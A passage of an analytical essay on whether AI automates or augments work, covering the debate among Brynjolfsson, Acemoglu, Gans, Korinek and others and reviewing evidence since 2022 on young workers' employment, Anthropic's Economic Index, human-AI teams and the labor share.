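New tasks may also not go to the workers who need them. Acemoglu and colleagues report that between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared across the whole range of occupations, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, machines displaced many people in production and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

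Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little pro-worker AI, and they suggest nine policy directions. Governments could steer the AI used in health care and education, build up their own expertise, fund pro-worker projects through grants, and hold prize competitions. They could also tax labor and capital more evenly, strengthen competition between firms, give workers a say in how employers use AI, protect workers' expertise from what Acemoglu and colleagues call theft, and loosen occupational licensing. Protecting expertise is the most relevant to the Turing Trap, because it could limit employers' ability to record what workers know and then replace them.

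Gans, who had helped write *The Turing Transformation*, replied that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be pro-worker. The 2026 proposal gives the example of an AI assistant for teachers, which might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans points out that it might equally let more people teach well, which would spread expertise and increase competition among teachers. He would rather start by identifying what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution, and he calls the proposal's nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear connection to such a failure.

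He also compares the spreading of expertise to education. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly, and mass schooling ended their advantage, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to protect scarce expertise for its own sake. But the analogy fails because people who learn to read keep that ability and can take it to another employer, while someone who works well only with an AI tool depends on whoever sells it. In the Turing Transformation model, a higher price for the tool alone can wipe out the whole gain in pay.

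Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that the effect on workers depends on the economy, not on the technology. Fertilizer automates none of a farmworker's tasks, but it reduces the need for farmworkers because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines did part of a bank teller's job, but they also led banks to open more branches, which helped keep tellers employed. The iPhone didn't imitate any human worker, but it made mobile banking possible, which reduced the need for branches and tellers.

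If that is right, a funding agency can't certify a research project as pro-worker, because the outcome depends on customers and employers whom the researchers don't control. Tadepalli thinks more highly of tax reform, competition policy and protection of workers' expertise, but sees them as ways to redistribute the gains from AI. A lighter tax on wages does leave workers with more money, but it also changes which machines are worth buying, and so affects what AI companies try to sell.

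Brynjolfsson had conceded much of this at Brookings in 2022, when he called the line between automation and augmentation "very tricky" to draw. He listed six things that decide whether a technology raises wages:

- how far it substitutes for people
- how far it complements them
- how customers respond to lower prices
- what people buy as they get richer
- how the supply of labor responds to pay
- how firms reorganize the work

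An engineer has some influence over the first two and very little over the rest. The objection therefore does little to weaken Brynjolfsson's case for broad tax incentives, but it casts more doubt on his hope that better benchmarks would lead researchers to build AI that helps workers.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, argues this about AI's safety risks. Acemoglu would keep AI within safe domains, while Gans worries that this would stifle experiments and thinks people can learn to manage harms as they appear. He does not apply the argument to jobs there, but it would fit his doubts about pro-worker AI. Waiting works well for harms that people can later undo. But if the Turing Trap is real, workers who waited for clear evidence of it might by then have lost the power to respond.

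### When machines can do every step

Anton Korinek, the economist who interviewed Brynjolfsson at Brookings, asked whether the trap might be unavoidable in the long run. When a process has several steps that depend on each other, automating some of them makes the rest more valuable, which benefits the people who do them, but once machines can do every step, those workers are no longer needed. Korinek added that the human brain's abilities are finite, so unless progress stops, machines should eventually be able to do every step.

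Suppose a product sells for $100 and takes ten one-hour steps to make. If people do every step, they can earn at most $10 an hour on average. If machines take over nine steps at almost no cost and the price holds, the remaining hour of work could be worth nearly $100. But if a machine can then do the last step for $5, nobody will pay a person more than $5 for it. Wages could therefore keep rising until shortly before they collapse, much as Kulveit and colleagues warned. The taxi trade may be an example. Digital maps automated navigation and brought in millions of drivers, and now driverless taxis are spreading through American cities.

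Brynjolfsson first answered that automating one step in a process may make another step valuable. Later in the conversation he accepted the main point. He expected people to remain indispensable for "a few decades", and thought that new institutions would then have to give them political and bargaining power even though they were no longer indispensable. He did not see this as a problem for 2022 or even 2030, because childcare, care for the elderly, teaching and deliveries still needed people.

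This is a big concession, because it makes augmentation a way to gain time before the trap closes and leaves the lasting solution to institutions that Brynjolfsson did not describe. How much time it gains depends on how fast AI improves. He mentioned that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had talked about 2029 as the year when machines could do most of what people do, but guessed that it would take somewhat longer.

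Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a tool that replaces people must be almost flawless, while a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible. That is a reason to expect replacement to take longer, but the advantage of tools that assist people shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes. If people are going to need new institutions, it makes sense to demand them while employers still need their labor.

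Korinek also asked why anyone should want to preserve a system in which most people must work for a living. Economic models treat work as a burden, and paid labor has been the main source of income for only about 250 years. If AI can do the work, society could support people in other ways and free them to do what they like.

Brynjolfsson replied that many people find meaning in work. He pointed again to places where jobs have disappeared, where deaths from suicide and addiction are especially high even though many people get disability or welfare payments. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people in those places also lost income and status, and the payments were often small. Nobody knows how they would have done on a good income in a society where hardly anyone had a job.

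His other reply was the essay's point that people who live on payments have no labor to withhold if the payments shrink. This argument is much better because it applies even if everyone would enjoy the leisure. But it supports giving people some form of power, and work is only one source of that. Owning shares in the companies that own the machines might be another, since taking away someone's property is usually harder than cutting a benefit. By the end, the two economists largely agreed that people should earn a decent living from their jobs for now, and that society might need another way to distribute income later.

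### If full automation is coming anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, deny that there is a real choice between automation and augmentation. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up the automation of entire jobs, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited, and then to replace them because full replacement is far more competitive. Even with a better vacuum cleaner, a person can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

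Barnett and colleagues support this with a broader theory that inventions depend on earlier inventions and tend to appear soon after they become possible. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same method of making aluminum in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also argue that societies can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is desirable as well, because it could bring vast wealth and medical cures that greatly extend lives.

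The examples are good evidence that no single inventor or company can stop a technology, but they reveal much less about the order in which technologies arrive and nothing about who owns the results. Unger and Narayanan's proposal, for instance, would create new records of expert work, and which tools become possible next would depend partly on whether anyone pays for those records. Barnett and colleagues also accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible. They do not discuss who would control the machines in a fully automated economy, which is a large part of the Turing Trap argument.

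Critics can't defeat the case for steering AI just by showing that full automation will come eventually. They would also need to show that policy can't change its timing enough to matter, that the rules made in the meantime won't affect who holds power afterward, or that a delay would do more harm than those rules would do good. Their point about medical cures is a serious start on the last of these, since people would die while waiting for the cures.

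But equal taxes on labor and capital would not require any country to give up AI, and a decade's delay would be long enough to change the laws on ownership and income. Policy could still make a difference even in their main example, nuclear weapons. Several countries built them, but most have none, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

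## What the evidence since 2022 says on the points in dispute

### Automation, augmentation and young workers

Brynjolfsson and his critics interpret a well-known study he co-wrote in opposite ways. In *Generative AI at Work*, published in final form in 2025, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during each chat, which agents could use or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who already had it with those still waiting for it.

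According to two literature reviews, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) and *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early version of the study covered 5,179 agents and found that the assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 14 percent. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the best agents gained almost nothing. Agents with the assistant also quit less often.

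Brynjolfsson calls the tool augmentation because the agents still run the conversation and get more done, while Agrawal and colleagues call it automation of the experts' skill. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports an experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes the earlier results as consistent with an AI that spreads the practices of more capable agents, a description that fits either label.

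The company now has a usable copy of what its best agents know, which matters more for the Turing Trap than the label does. This helps novices right away, but it also makes the experts easier to replace. The study can't show which effect is larger for workers as a whole, because it measured productivity at one company and not hiring across the industry. If the number of customer problems stayed the same, a 14 percent gain would let a company manage with 12 percent fewer agents. The Alibaba experiment also raises some doubt about the quality of the extra work. AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but it disrupted the work of the top agents, and customers were no less likely to come back within three days.

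Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied employment using records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed group 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the fall came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

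Novices gained the most from the assistant in the customer-support study, yet customer service is one of the occupations where Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) shows substantial declines for young workers. A tool that lets beginners do nearly as well as experienced workers may also let a company employ fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then tested the essay's main distinction, between automation and augmentation. They used data from the Anthropic Economic Index. For this index, the AI company Anthropic samples conversations with its model Claude and matches them to work tasks. Claude itself classifies the conversations as automation, augmentation or neither. An occupation scores high on automation if people hand over the work to Claude in a large share of the conversations about its tasks.

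In a regression that included automation, augmentation and total use together, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation of extra automation. The reduction was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Augmentation made no measurable difference for the youngest workers, but was associated with about 2 points of extra growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

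This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of the claim that automation is worse for workers than augmentation. The result favors Brynjolfsson, though he also helped design the test. The evidence that automation goes with fewer jobs for young workers is much stronger than the evidence that augmentation creates jobs for them. Anthropic also collected the conversations well after employment had begun to diverge. Occupations already short of junior staff may have turned to Claude for junior work, in which case the shortage would be partly a cause of the automation.

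### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Young workers after 2022 faced other changes. Interest rates had risen, remote work had made beginners harder to train, and the pandemic had disrupted schooling. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in percentage points |
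| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap and remote work explains a little, but adjusting for education cuts it in half, and the estimate of what remains is too imprecise to rule out zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that AI may act through education, since language models are good at the codified knowledge that people learn from textbooks. They find that employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on practice. This resembles the essay's argument that know-how protects people less once someone has written it down. However, the pattern for codified knowledge also loses significance after an adjustment for education, so the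 data can't distinguish a weak market for graduates from AI doing graduates' work.

Employment in exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release. The authors reply that exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since dropped about 17 points below it, which is further than a return to normal should have taken them.

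The smaller gap in national data is a harder objection to answer. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. Entry-level white-collar work does seem to have declined, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole country.

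Studies that compare firms have produced conflicting results. The lab's indicators report cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI caused the decline, one would expect it to be steeper at the firms that encouraged AI use most, unless firms cut hiring in anticipation or workers used the tools anyway. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet tell how much of the change AI caused.

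AI has barely affected pay. Base salary trends differ little by age or exposure to AI, which is a problem for the theory that workers lose bargaining power first and then income. But salaries adjust slowly, and the ADP figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in exposed jobs. For now, AI seems to harm people who never got hired, and they had no bargaining position inside the firm to lose.

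### Is AI use moving toward automation?

Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types. It counts two as automation, in which people hand over a whole task or pass back results or error messages until the task is done. It counts the other three as augmentation, in which people work through a task with Claude, learn from it or have it check their work.

Use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, shifted for a while toward automation, contrary to Brynjolfsson's hopes, and then back toward augmentation. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent, and that automation as a whole had overtaken augmentation by roughly 49 percent to 47. In November 2025, Anthropic counted 52 percent of conversations as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. The trade publication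 PPC Land puts augmentation at 53 percent in February 2026.

In January 2026 Anthropic described automation as still dominant among companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. Its share had dropped sharply by February, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how the index classifies workflows. Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling again for the June report, so any trend will be hard to follow for long.

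The automated share of conversations can also fall while the number of automated conversations rises. If total conversations doubled while the share fell from 49 to 45 percent, automated conversations would still increase by more than 80 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that the form of a conversation is weak evidence of its effect on jobs. A shopkeeper who spends an afternoon refining a contract with Claude is collaborating, but a lawyer may have lost a client. If the same shopkeeper tells Claude to build a website the shop could never have afforded, that counts as automation, although nobody has lost work. The classification describes how a user works with Claude, so it can miss the effects on other people that matter to the Turing Trap.

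Delegation can also help the person who delegates. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and so has more time for strategy and judgment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly said in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Lawyers benefit if clients want much more strategic advice, but they lose out if one lawyer can now handle the strategy of ten. Brynjolfsson accepts that the categories overlap. In McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he says of coding that AI can "both substitute and augment, often within the same role".

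### Can people remain indispensable?

In 2022 Brynjolfsson had two reasons to think that people would stay necessary for a long time. Machine learning could not do every task in any of the 950 occupations he had studied, and many ordinary human tasks were harder to automate than tasks beyond human ability. Nobody seems to have repeated the 950-occupation study with current systems in a way that would show whether its finding still holds, but reports from AI companies give some idea of how much has changed.

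OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of the company's own research its AI agents can do. As Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

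AI can therefore still do only part of an AI researcher's job, as Brynjolfsson would have predicted. But the share doubled in about seven months, in a highly skilled occupation. OpenAI says that people are still central to AI development, and a project would be hard to run with agents that fail at more than half of such tasks. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, at a company with a strong incentive to make its tools work, so they may not apply to a hospital or a law firm.

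The claim about superhuman tasks has held up better as an account of what AI can do than as reassurance about the role left for people. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds the set of links connecting a network with the lowest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size. As Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan had reached this speed on average in 1995 with a method that relies on random choices, but reaching it without them, as the new method does, had remained an open problem. The result is the sort of new achievement that Brynjolfsson wanted from AI. But he expected people to do the new things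 with the machine's help, and here the machine did most of the inventing, which is Daedalus's job in the ancient Greece thought experiment.

Comforting a baby is still safe from automation. The Stanford lab reports that employment of the youngest home health aides has grown, and language models do little of the work aides do. But being hard to automate has limited value for aides, because many other people can learn the work, and it has never earned them good pay.

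People might also remain necessary as partners, if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

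Across the experiments, teams of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better, probably because people did not know when to overrule it. Adding a person raised the AI's score by 17 points in one case and lowered it by 4 in another. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions.

The AI systems in these experiments were far weaker than today's, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes that teamwork will protect jobs, because AI is now the better partner in many more tasks. But most of the experiments gave people little training in working with the system, and a better division of labor might change the result. The centaur evaluations that Brynjolfsson's lab is preparing could test this with current models. Productivity studies like the customer-support one can't,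 because they compare people with and without AI and include no test of the AI working alone.

### Are income and power concentrating?

Total employment shows no sign of a trap so far. Across all ages, employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale, using a national survey, found little relation between AI exposure and changes in total employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes the effects on the labor market as small and somewhat mixed.

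Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post in an August interview that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", as quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects much more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unremarkable unemployment rate. He still thinks that tax policy pushes managers to replace workers, and that companies are closing off entry-level jobs.

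He also thinks American productivity growth of over 2 percent a year, the best sustained run since the late 1990s, reflects the first gains from AI. Carollo and colleagues think this pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. If they are right, most of the gains have yet to arrive, and it is too early to ask who will get them.

High employment would not refute Brynjolfsson's argument, because people can all have jobs while their pay falls behind and their employers find them easier to replace. The labor share is a better measure, and it looks worse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, among the lowest readings since the series began in 1947. The Stanford lab reported in August 2026 that the share going to capital was still rising. The capital share is one of only two indicators,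 out of the lab's twelve, that the lab classes as strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation. Three others show mild evidence and seven show none.

"Strong" seems too generous here. The lab describes the rise in capital's share as long-running, and a trend that began long before generative AI would probably have continued for a few years without it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policy decisions that gave employers more power, and says that technology had little to do with it. This may be too strong as well, since employers with more power also gain more from a machine that can replace their staff. But because a falling labor share may have other causes, it can't by itself confirm the Turing Trap.

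None of these studies tests whether losing labor income causes people to lose political influence, which the "trap" in the name depends on. Payroll data cannot test this, because a test would have to compare how governments treat groups whose labor has lost its value with how they treat similar groups whose labor has kept its value.

The closest evidence is about voting. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found in *Political Machinery* that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had installed more robots. This looks similar to the backlash against free trade. But most people in those places still had jobs and paid taxes, so we can't infer from their votes how a state would treat citizens whose work it no longer needed.
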